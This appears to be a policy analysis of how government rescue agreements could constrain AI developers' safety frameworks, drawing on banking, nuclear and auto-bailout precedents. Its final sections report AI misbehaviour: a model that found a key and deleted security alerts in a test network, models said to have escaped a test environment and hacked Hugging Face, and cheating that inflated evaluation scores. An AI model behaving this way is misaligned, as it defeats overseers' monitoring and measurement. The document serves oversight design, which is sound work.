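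| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 84 | 63 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 64 | 38 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 54 | 17 |

A team of five could review Anthropic's rewrite in about 34 working days if every change needed consent, or 24 if only changes that weakened the framework did. If each decision took five days instead of two, the two reviews would take 86 and 58 working days.

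Requiring approval only for changes that weaken the framework reduces the review work on Anthropic's rewrite by only about 30%, because most of its changes were weakenings. It reduces the work on Google DeepMind's version 3.1 by about two-thirds, because that version mostly tightened the framework. This is sensible because a developer that strengthens its commitments gets a quick answer, while one that weakens many at once has to wait.

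The count probably overstates the number of separate questions, because many of Anthropic's changes followed from a single decision to divide its old promises into its own plans and its recommendations for the industry. Zhu grouped 392 changes across eight revisions by the section of the framework they fell in, which produced 170 groups. At the same ratio, Anthropic's 86 changes would become about 37 groups, or 75 staff-days. However, a developer could bundle a bad change with several good ones and ask for a single answer, so officials should be free to approve part of a group.

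Even the most pessimistic figure, 430 staff-days, is about two years of one person's work. That cost is trivial next to a loan of tens of billions of dollars. It will be harder to find people who can do the work and to finish it before the developer moves on to its next version.

### Deadlines, silence and emergencies

Banking law gives the clearest rules on timing. Under the U.S. Code, a bank whose capital falls below the required minimum must generally submit a restoration plan within 45 days, and its regulator must generally decide within another 60. The regulator may accept the plan only if it is based on realistic assumptions, is likely to succeed and would not appreciably increase the bank's risk. For national banks, eCFR's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) requires the regulator's prior approval to amend an accepted plan, and the bank must carry out the existing plan until the regulator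 approves the change.

If the government does not respond to a proposed change, the change is not approved. The more detailed rule for the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, keeps each bank bound by every obligation in its plan until the regulator amends or ends it in writing, according to the eCFR.

In nuclear law, by contrast, a plant's proposal to reduce the commitments in its quality-assurance programme counts as accepted if the NRC does not respond within 60 days. *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, an NRC draft that never replaced the current rule, would have gone further for emergency plans by letting plants make all changes without prior approval and treating a change as accepted after 180 days without an NRC response.

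Treating silence as consent protects a company from slow officials, but it also rewards large filings at awkward times. A developer could submit 86 changes in the week before Christmas and hope that the deadline passed. If silence means refusal, officials can block a change without ever explaining why. The better choice depends on the kind of change. The periods in this table are suggestions:

| Kind of change | What the developer does | Time for the government | If the government is silent |
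|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening, including mixed changes and new exceptions | Applies for consent | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 days with written reasons | The old text stays in force, and the developer can demand a decision within five working days |
| Strengthening or addition | Gives notice in advance | 10 working days to object that it is really a weakening | The change takes effect |
| Corrected spelling, job title or link | Reports it within 30 days | None | The change is already in effect |
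| Emergency departure | Acts, then reports within 24 hours | 14 days to extend it | The departure ends |

The 30-day period, with a single extension, comes from the law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as PolicyRisk's *Title 12, Banks and Banking* summarises it. Regulators of national banks have 60 days, which would be too long for ordinary revisions. Anthropic's four revisions after its February 2026 rewrite came about 34 days apart on average, so under a 60-day period a second revision would often have arrived before officials had decided on the first. The ten-day wait for changes that strengthen the framework does little harm, because a developer can follow a stricter practice before the framework requires it.

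Some emergencies leave no time to get government approval. A developer might discover that attackers are using a monitoring tool its framework requires, and need to switch it off that night. Nuclear plants may depart from their licences in an emergency if they must act at once to protect the public and no permitted action would clearly protect it as well. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure.

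Even this short rule led to confusion about who was in charge. According to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*, the agency held that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. An industry template instead required the highest-ranking official to get approval from a senior operator. A rescue agreement should name the person who decides and a deputy. It should also limit the exception to steps that reduce risk, and it should not treat a rival's product launch as an emergency.

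The government may also need to act quickly, for example if a change it approved turns out to be dangerous. Under the eCFR rules, the regulator of national banks can skip the usual notice and order an undercapitalised bank to act immediately. The bank has 14 days to appeal and the regulator has 60 days to consider it, but the order normally stays in force meanwhile. A rescue agreement could let the government restore the safety framework's previous wording immediately, with the same terms for appeal.

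### What happened when governments refused

The Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979 allowed up to $1.5 billion in loan guarantees and set up a Loan Guarantee Board to decide whether Chrysler qualified. The board could commit to a guarantee only after finding that Chrysler had submitted a satisfactory operating plan. The plan had to cover four financial years and show that the company could survive after that without more federal help.

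Chrysler drew $1.2 billion in three instalments between June 1980 and February 1981. Its sales fell short of its forecasts, and before agreeing to the third instalment, the government's loan guarantee board demanded and got a revised plan with new concessions from workers and lenders. Chrysler repaid the loans in 1983, years early. The board could insist on a better plan because Chrysler still needed the next $400 million, which is a reason to hold back the last instalment until late in the agreement.

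The 2009 car rescue is an example of outright refusal. The government had lent General Motors and Chrysler a combined $17.4 billion on condition that they submit restructuring plans by February 17. A task force, working with outside advisers, took about six weeks to judge the plans, and on March 30 the Obama administration rejected both. The loan terms allowed the government to demand its money back, but it lent more instead, giving Chrysler 30 days and General Motors 60 to produce better plans. General Motors' chief executive resigned at the administration's request. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on April 30 and General Motors on June 1, both with government finance for the restructuring.

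The refusals were credible because the government had worked out what would happen next, so it didn't have to choose between accepting a bad plan and closing the companies. A drafter can give the government the same flexibility by adopting the banking rule that the old plan stays binding until a new one is approved. If the government refuses a change, the developer keeps following its existing framework and nobody has to call in a loan.

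But the carmakers' plans were about whether a company could make money, and officials could check them against sales figures and bank balances. Officials would find it much harder to use numbers to defend refusing to let a developer rewrite a threshold for automated research.

Under the U.S. Code, an undercapitalised bank that fails "in any material respect" to implement its approved plan falls into a harsher category. Its regulator can then restrict its growth, make it sell shares or order it to dismiss senior managers. A bank that never submits an acceptable plan faces the same treatment, so it can't avoid these measures by stalling.

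Congress chose similar wording for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Under the old law, the test was whether the company made reasonable efforts in good faith to comply with its plan. According to an amendment note in the U.S. Code, Congress replaced this test with whether the company complied "in any material respect". A drafter should make the same choice, since a developer can nearly always show that it tried.

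These rules have a mixed record. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that they had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis. One reason was that a bank's capital falls after the damage is done. An approval clause has a similar limit. It takes effect only when a developer proposes to weaken its framework, and by then the company may already have trained the model that gave it a reason to want the change.

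### Slow and inexpert approval

The NRC now accepts much of the case against prior approval. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the large revision of licensing rules that the agency proposed in July 2026. At Vogtle 3 and 4, two reactors in Georgia, the builder had to ask permission for design changes that the NRC now thinks "may not have been important to safety", partly because applicants had put more detail than necessary into the part of the design that only the NRC could change. A rescue agreement could repeat this mistake if it required consent to change any sentence of the framework. It should require consent only for changes to the commitments it lists as binding.

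Another problem, which anyone who tests AI models will recognise, is that under current rules a plant may need a licence amendment merely to use a better method of analysis than the one in its safety report. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes to let plants change methods on their own if they follow an acceptable programme for checking that their models are credible. Regulators would then review the checking procedure instead of each new model.

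The same approach would suit AI evaluations. The government could approve a procedure for replacing tests when it signs the agreement. The developer might have to run the old and new tests on the same model, give officials both sets of results, and explain any case where the new test is easier to pass. It could then replace the test without further approval, but would still need consent to change the threshold that the test is meant to detect.

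This would also reduce the need for expert staff, though not remove it. Judging whether a looser security standard matters takes someone who understands how attackers steal model weights, and most such people work for developers or intelligence agencies. The government could borrow staff from the federal review of frontier models that began in 2026, or hire outside reviewers and charge the developer, much as the NRC bills plants for its reviews. The 2009 task force's record suggests that a small temporary team can do competent work under pressure, but it dealt with car companies, which many independent analysts followed.

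Officials who are unsure of themselves may refuse every change, or approve every change because the developer sounds confident. Approving everything seems more likely when the developer is also their main source of information. Requiring a written opinion from an expert with no ties to the company, at least for changes to thresholds and to conditions for pausing, would help with both problems.

### An approver with interests of its own

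This assumes that the government wants the developer to keep its commitments, but a government that has put money into a company also wants it to do well. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI sought in the autumn, the 5% stake it reportedly considered offering the government would be worth $62.5 billion. If refusing a change delayed a major release and cut the company's value by a tenth, the government would lose more than $6 billion on paper. A lender has a milder version of the same problem, because it needs the developer to earn enough to repay.

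There is little direct evidence on whether public ownership makes a safety regulator lenient, but the case of General Motors is suggestive. In 2007 and again in 2010, the federal road safety agency considered formally investigating airbags that failed to deploy in some of the company's cars, and declined both times. The cause was a faulty ignition switch, later linked to 124 deaths. The Treasury owned much of the company in 2010 but none of it in 2007, so ownership can't explain the whole failure. Still, the government's stake gave the regulator a possible motive for leniency in 2010, and that alone damages trust in it.

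The government is also a customer, and it has sought looser limits than a developer wanted. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

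Those limits concern how customers use the models, and Anthropic's safety framework is mostly about other things. But a rescue agreement may attach the company's Usage Policy, which the framework refers to. An approval clause would not let the Pentagon rewrite that policy, because only the developer can propose a change. But the clause wouldn't offer much protection, because a government that controls the next instalment of rescue money can suggest that the developer propose the change, and then approve it.

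Officials who see AI as a race with China, or who share David Sacks's view that a fall in AI investment would risk a recession, have a further reason to approve changes that weaken the framework. They may see a change that speeds up the next model as a benefit.

Approval could be left to a body independent of the president, and the Chrysler loan guarantee board was a partial example. Its three voting members were the Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office. The president could remove only the Treasury secretary at will. A drafter probably could not copy that membership today, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive powers to the comptroller general, whom it can remove.

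A regulatory commission is a weaker safeguard than its formal independence suggests. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its rules, and the next month he dismissed one of its commissioners. The July 2026 proposal resulted from that order. Its changes may be good, and the NRC gives technical reasons for them, but a developer and its critics would both have to expect that a federal approver's standards might change with the administration.

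The agreement could instead create a small panel whose members serve fixed terms, can be removed only for misconduct, and cannot hold shares in any AI developer. The government and the developer would each choose some of the members, either freely or from a list drawn up by a neutral body. The panel would need access to classified information for some decisions, which would let the government exclude people it dislikes. The panel would also be untested, and it could do serious harm by wrongly approving or wrongly blocking a change.

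Requiring the approver to publish its reasons would take fewer resources and would work with any approver. The law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as PolicyRisk summarises it, protects the company by requiring the regulator to explain in writing why it has rejected a plan or needs more time. An approver with a conflict of interest may agree too easily, so the rescue agreement should require reasons for approvals as well. Each decision could list the changes, state why they do not reduce the framework's effectiveness and disclose what the government stands to gain. Officials could withhold details that would help an attacker, but they should have to publish that each change was made and whether it strengthens or weakens the framework.

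The agreement should also separate the officials who decide on changes to the safety framework from those who manage the loan or buy the developer's products. No department should be able to trade its consent for better terms on the products it buys.

The developer and the government can still agree to drop a safety duty by amending the agreement itself, which lets them skip the approval procedure. The drafter can make this slower and more visible by requiring them to publish any amendment 30 days before it takes effect and send it to Congress. A stronger rule would require the consent of someone outside the deal, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic or the two state attorneys general who already hold commitments from OpenAI. But a government in the middle of a crisis may not want to give anyone else a veto, and the developer may not either.

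## Setting minimum requirements the framework must meet

With minimum requirements, the developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes, because the government's list of duties applies wherever the framework is less strict or leaves a subject out. For example, if the agreement requires the developer to re-test its released models every six months, it must do so even if its framework sets a twelve-month interval or the developer deletes the passage on re-testing.

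Minimum requirements give officials less work than an approval clause, because officials check the developer's conduct and can ignore most of its edits to the framework. The requirements can also cover subjects the developer never mentioned, which a fixed-version clause cannot do. But the agreement protects only what the requirements cover. If the framework promises re-testing every three months and the requirements set no interval, the developer can switch to every six months without asking anyone.

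### Borrowing from other developers

A drafter can build the list of minimum requirements from the best provisions in existing frameworks, because it is harder for a developer to argue that a requirement is impossible to meet if a competitor has already publicly promised the same thing. Stelling and colleagues did much of this work when they scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI. But developers revise their frameworks often, so the drafter has to check that each provision is still in the current version.

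G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest for outside review because it promised annual external audits of its compliance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework promised a similar review, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. G42 advertised the annual reviews when it launched its framework, which was still on its website in February 2026. But the summary posted beside the framework does not mention an external audit, and G42 does not appear to have published one, so its promise is weak evidence that such audits are practical. The Illinois law that requires them from 2028 is a better precedent.

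In the 2025 edition of its framework, Microsoft promised to re-test its models at least every six months, because further training and new tools can make a released model more capable. Microsoft starts with a quick assessment and examines a model more deeply only if it shows frontier capabilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) replaced that edition. Microsoft has since doubled the interval for discussing improvements to the framework, so a drafter should confirm that the re-testing promise is also in the newer text before citing it.

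Microsoft isn't the only precedent for a six-month interval. Under version 2.2, Anthropic re-tested after six months of accumulated improvements, and the Korean company Naver aims to evaluate its systems quarterly. OpenAI promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to decide every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, unless it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A minimum requirement should leave out that exception, because releases can be delayed.

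Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the board reverse a release decision or order a different course of action. OpenAI has promised to rewrite that document, and its newer governance framework does not restate the board's power but refers readers to the older document for details. A similar power would survive a rewrite, because OpenAI's 2025 commitments to two state attorneys general separately allow a safety committee to halt releases.

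The table adds other provisions from the frameworks as METR and Stelling and colleagues recorded them in 2025.

| Minimum requirement | Developer that promised it | What the drafter should add |
|---|---|---|
| Annual external audit | G42 | A check that safeguards work, as well as that staff followed procedure |
| Re-testing every six months | Microsoft | No exception for a model due to be replaced |
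| Board power to reverse a release | OpenAI | Test results for the board before the release |
| Tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses | OpenAI | The same version for outside testers |
| A halt to development if the required security is out of reach | G42 | The level of security required |
| A halt to development if tests for dangerous capabilities are not ready | Magic | A trigger that does not rely on one benchmark |
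| Regular emergency drills | NVIDIA | A government observer |
| Anonymous reporting of breaches by staff | Anthropic | A direct line to the government |

In some areas, the drafter has no good provision to borrow. For example, all twelve developers scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The government could easily write this duty itself, allowing the developer to remove only trade secrets and dangerous details. The frameworks were nearly as weak on looking for new kinds of risk, but OpenAI's 2023 beta framework included a team for this, so the drafter could borrow its wording.

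### What the 54% score means

To reach the 54% for all the best provisions combined, Stelling and colleagues took the highest score that any developer had achieved on each of the 65 criteria and then applied their usual weights. If $s_{ij}$ is developer $j$'s score on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, the combined score is:

$$C=\sum_i w_i\,\max_j s_{ij}$$

That works out as the average of the results for the four areas of risk management:

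$$\frac{47+39+54+75}{4}\approx 54$$

| Area | Best provisions combined | Median developer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Governance | 75% | 20% |

The score is useful in a negotiation because at least one developer has been willing to publish each provision behind it. The gap between the best provisions and the median is largest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist in banking and aviation, and that most AI developers have not adopted them. Risk analysis may lag because nobody has worked out how to do it well for AI. A government that wants quick results should therefore start with governance.

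But the score does not show that any company could follow all these provisions at once, or that the companies that wrote them keep their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as the frontier. Those companies may be better at some things, or may have found it easy to promise safeguards they did not expect to need soon.

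A score of 54% doesn't mean a developer has removed 54% of the risk, since a company could score well with a threshold set far too high. A government can also ask for more than 54%, since the calculation includes only what developers had volunteered.

### Risk limits, procedures and powers

The most direct requirement would be a limit on risk, such as a less than 1% chance each year of causing more than $500 million in damage. The developer could choose its own methods, but nobody could tell whether it was meeting the limit. A company whose true risk was 10% would still avoid causing that much damage in nine years out of ten. None of the twelve frameworks states what probability of severe harm the company would accept.

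Even the definition of severe harm is unsettled. OpenAI's governance framework includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while its Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A limit on how often safeguards fail is easier to test. The agreement could require that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around a model's restrictions succeed. If outside testers made 299 independent attempts and all of them failed, they could be about 95% confident that the rate was below 1% for attempts of that kind. But 1% is less strict than it sounds, because an attacker can keep trying:

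$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

If the failure rate were exactly 1%, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chances may be better. The limit is useful only if the developer also detects and blocks people who keep trying.

Procedural duties are easier to check because they leave dated records. An auditor can see when the developer ran a test, which version of the model it tested and when it released the model. The auditor will find it harder to tell whether the developer tried hard to find dangerous capabilities. The table therefore includes OpenAI's promise to test a version that almost never refuses, because a model could otherwise appear harmless only because it refused to answer.

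A testing duty also needs a rule for unfinished tests. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal testing before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that under this proposal the federal evaluator could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed a deadline. A rescue agreement should make the developer wait for the results but let it appeal if officials take too long.

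Reporting duties depend on what counts as an incident. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. A drafter can avoid much of this trouble by listing specific events, such as an outsider obtaining model weights or a model accessing a computer system without permission. The reporting deadline should run from when any employee learns of the event, so that a slow internal investigation does not delay the report.

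Organisational duties are the easiest to verify on paper. Anyone can confirm that the developer has appointed an officer with the authority to stop a release, but an officer who never uses that authority adds little. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or challenge those of others. The agreement should give the officer direct access to the board and a written record of each decision, and should prevent the chief executive, acting alone, from dismissing or overruling the officer.

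A board's power to reverse a release is also limited in practice, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall weights that the public has downloaded. The board has to decide on releases of downloadable weights beforehand. Naver's framework is a better template for these than OpenAI's, because it gives the final decision to the board or its risk committee from the start.

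| Duty | What outsiders can check | How a developer could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the yearly chance of a disaster below 1% | Almost nothing | Publish a favourable estimate |
| Keep the failure rate of safeguards below 1% | The result, if outsiders run the test | Train the model to resist that test alone |
| Test before release | Dates, methods and model version | Run an easy test |
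| Report listed incidents within three days | Dates, if the incident comes to light | Avoid looking for incidents |
| Appoint an officer who can stop a release | The officer's powers, budget and decisions | Choose someone who will never say no |

Most of the list should therefore be procedural and organisational duties, with a few limits on test results that outsiders can reproduce. Instead of meeting an overall risk limit, the developer could be required to report its estimate of the overall risk, its reasoning and the level of risk it is willing to accept.

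### Regulating the developer as a whole

The drafter also has to decide which models the duties cover. Many AI laws decide this by the amount of computing power used in training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that this is a poor guide to risk. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming in 2024, though its training almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Models can also improve when they get more computing power to answer each question, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

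Training compute is also hard to measure. A company might restart a failed training run or use one model to generate data for another, and it isn't obvious whether that computation should count. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers could exploit such questions to keep models just below the limit. They propose that laws should instead apply to large developers, identified by measures such as annual spending on AI research, and that the rules should often concern the company's activities as a whole.

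Their paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment, is about statutes and doesn't recommend particular safety duties. In a rescue, the government already knows which company it is dealing with, so it doesn't need a spending test. But the argument still matters for the scope of the duties. If the agreement covered only released models above a certain size, the developer could use a dangerous model internally without testing it, or fail to protect research secrets that would help a rival build one. An agreement that covers the whole company and its subsidiaries avoids both problems.

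Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that audits should cover internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. They describe four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. A rescue agreement could specify the required level, since "audit" alone could mean a brief review of documents.

The developer will still need to know which models to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules must apply to the models themselves. Microsoft's two-stage approach would work well, with a quick assessment of every model the company releases or uses for important internal work, and a deeper one of any that shows signs of dangerous ability. The agreement would then not need a limit on computing power.

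### Keeping the minimum current

A list of requirements written in 2026 could become outdated well before a five-year loan ends. The simplest remedy is to review the list on a fixed date each year. OpenAI already plans to assess its governance framework at least every twelve months, taking account of changes in the law, model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. A rescue agreement could also require an earlier review after a serious incident or when a model reaches a new capability threshold.

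If both sides must agree to any change in the minimum requirements, the developer can refuse, and by then the government has probably paid most of the money. If the government can change the requirements alone, the developer has agreed to duties it cannot predict. A reasonable compromise would let the government add duties within subjects named in the agreement, after giving notice, inviting comments and publishing its reasons. Federal agencies generally have to follow such a process when they write binding rules, but the law exempts matters relating to loans and contracts, so the agreement would have to require it. Khan adds that a body free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. In a rescue, that party would usually be the developer.

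The agreement could instead refer to an outside standard and require the developer to follow the latest edition. This works fairly well for information security, which has established standards, but badly for newer risks. Khan observes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control over AI systems, or AI that improves itself. Until such methods exist, a duty to follow the standard would require nothing of the developer on those risks. Standards bodies can also weaken their standards, so the developer should have to follow the edition in force at signing wherever that is stricter.

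A third approach is to tie the requirements to what other developers do, for example by requiring any safeguard that at least two competitors have adopted. The requirements could then improve without negotiation, but they could also weaken if rivals abandon safeguards. OpenAI once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", as Fortune (2025) reported, but later adopted its clause on competitors' unprotected models.

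The drafter could stop the standard from falling by letting competitors' practices add requirements to the list but not remove them. Rivals would then have an incentive to announce expensive safeguards they did not intend to use, since the announcement would bind the rescued company. The rule should therefore count only safeguards that an independent auditor has seen in operation, although this would make it slow to add requirements because few such audits exist.

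An annual review seems the best basis, with outside standards for security and competitors' practices as evidence for the reviewers.

### The case against minimums

The most common worry is that a company that has met the minimum legal requirements will see no reason to do more. OpenAI offers some evidence for this. It designed its governance framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and says there only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. It makes its stronger promises about the board in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework.

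Yet OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework when it published the other one. OpenAI (2026) called the older document "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. Developers were also weakening their frameworks before any law set a minimum, so it would be unfair to blame minimums for every later retreat. But a rescued company will be looking for costs to cut, and may still drop safety practices that exceed the minimum. The agreement could require 30 days' notice before the developer stops any such practice. The developer could still make the change, but the government would have time to add the practice to the list of requirements.

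The rescued developer can also object that its rivals will not have the same duties. This objection is weak for many items on the list. An audit that cost $50 million a year would equal about 0.1% of OpenAI's operating loss at its recent rate, and the company would be getting money that its rivals were not. In 2009 Congress limited executive pay at banks that had taken rescue funds, but not at their competitors. Several large banks then hurried to repay the government, partly to escape the limits. If a developer could end its safety duties by repaying early, they might last only a few months, so a minimum period matters more here than the fairness of the terms.

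The complaint is much stronger against a requirement to halt development, because less careful rivals could continue during the pause. The government could require halts only in the most serious cases, but the company would still be at some disadvantage until a law set the same rule for every developer.

Finally, officials might choose the wrong measures. Borrowing from existing frameworks makes impossible demands less likely, but the borrowed provisions may still not work. For example, a re-test after six months could be too late for a model that gains powerful new tools within weeks. The agreement can let the developer propose a substitute if it shows that the new measure protects at least as well. It can also set expiry dates for duties outside the core ones, so that officials have to justify keeping them. The core duties on testing, security and outside access should not expire, because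 a distracted or sympathetic government could then end them by doing nothing.

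## Who decides whether a loosely defined threshold has been crossed

Under any of the three designs, someone has to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because many of the most important duties begin only then. Developers now decide this for themselves. A dispute in early 2026 over one of OpenAI's models illustrates what a compliance judge would face.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

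On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Within days, The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by skipping safeguards its framework required at that level. Those safeguards protect against misalignment, in which the model itself pursues harmful aims, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

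The disputed words are in one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the safeguards column for "High" cyber capability, OpenAI requires strong protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use inside the company, with no other condition. But in the risk column, OpenAI writes that a model able to get around its monitoring could be dangerous "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

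The Midas Project applies the safeguards column as written, while OpenAI adds the condition from the risk column. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, so it concluded that the safeguards weren't required. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that the same report's introduction describes OpenAI as activating the safeguards that go with a "High" rating.

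The Midas Project's reading is the better one, though a court might not agree. The framework already had a place for OpenAI's argument. A developer that has to show it is safe from a misaligned model writes a safeguards report, where it can claim that the model can't act autonomously, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then assesses the evidence. OpenAI instead used the model's supposed lack of autonomy as a reason not to need the safeguards at all. Its reading does have some basis, because a safeguard exists to deal with a risk, and part of the risk in that row depends on autonomy.

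The choice of reading mattered because OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it conceded would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

Even on OpenAI's reading, a judge would have had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes and the opinion of its own experts. The evidence in the system card is mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks.

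OpenAI assumed that the model had "High" cyber capability because it could not rule this out. It could not measure the model's autonomy well either, but it assumed that the model fell below the threshold. A contract should specify which assumption applies when a capability is uncertain.

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the claim, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). No official finding had appeared by early December.

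In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to give each new model a risk level from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. In September, The Midas Project also said it could find no such levels for GPT-5.6 or its successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI had assessed both models under the Preparedness Framework and denied breaking the law. A rescue agreement that attaches both frameworks should therefore require a finding under each.

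California did sue OpenAI on November 16, but over a different event. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that the testing endangered the public. The nuisance claim lets the state argue that the testing was dangerous without first proving what a loosely defined threshold means.

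### How measurement adds to the problem

Even if the parties agree on what a threshold means, the result can depend on how the tester scores the model. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. An intermediate approach gave 71 hours. If a contract had set the threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, the model would have stayed below it under the first scoring method and crossed it under the other two.

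It's debatable whether a model that cheats on a test should be recorded as failing it. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex had to reach a target without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, but found a key in a log, used it to delete the alerts and then reached the target. OpenAI fixed the loophole and recorded a failure because the model couldn't complete the repaired version. But the company also called the trick realistic, and it would have been useful to a real attacker. Counting it as a success would have raised the model's pass rate from 12 of 15 networks to 13.

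The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI counts a network as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 tries. If a model succeeds on 10% of independent tries, it will pass about 81% of the time:

$$1-0.9^{16}\approx 0.81$$

A tester who allowed only one attempt would usually record a failure for the same model.

Timing is another difficulty. On July 25, Fortune (2026) quoted two outside critics who thought that a model OpenAI was using internally already met the framework's definition of "Critical" cyber capability. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, asked whether OpenAI disputed this. On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach that level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had.

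The 25 days between the two announcements could matter a great deal under a contract, because under the framework OpenAI is supposed to halt development of a "Critical" model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI did introduce monitoring that added about 20% to its computing needs. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became "Critical", but the rewrite was unfinished when Astra did.

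Anthropic's threshold for automated research specifies a number, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but is still hard to apply. Anthropic itself measures the pace, largely from data that outsiders cannot see. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the nonprofit METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on models it expected to build.

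*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an article by Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi), reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. If a government had to prove that the pace had at least doubled, an estimate with that range would probably not be enough. Anthropic would also fail if it had to prove that the pace had not doubled, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof.

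Better tests may not solve this soon. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure".

### Five possible judges

The agreement could give the decision to the developer, a government evaluator, a private auditor, a panel of experts, or an arbitrator or court. The ratings here are rough judgments:

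| Judge | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, by signed certificate | Complete | High | None | Days | Developer |
| Government evaluator | Whatever the agreement grants | High, but in few people | Good towards the developer, doubtful towards other officials | Weeks | Taxpayers, or the developer through a fee |
| Private auditor | Documents, systems and interviews | Good on procedure, often weak on AI | Depends on who hires and can dismiss it | Weeks or months | Usually the developer |
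| Expert panel | Whatever the agreement grants | Very high, if well chosen | Good, if members hold no stake | Weeks | Both sides, or the developer |
| Arbitrator or court | Can order disclosure | Low, so relies on expert witnesses | Very high | Months or years | Each side, with some costs perhaps shifted to the loser |

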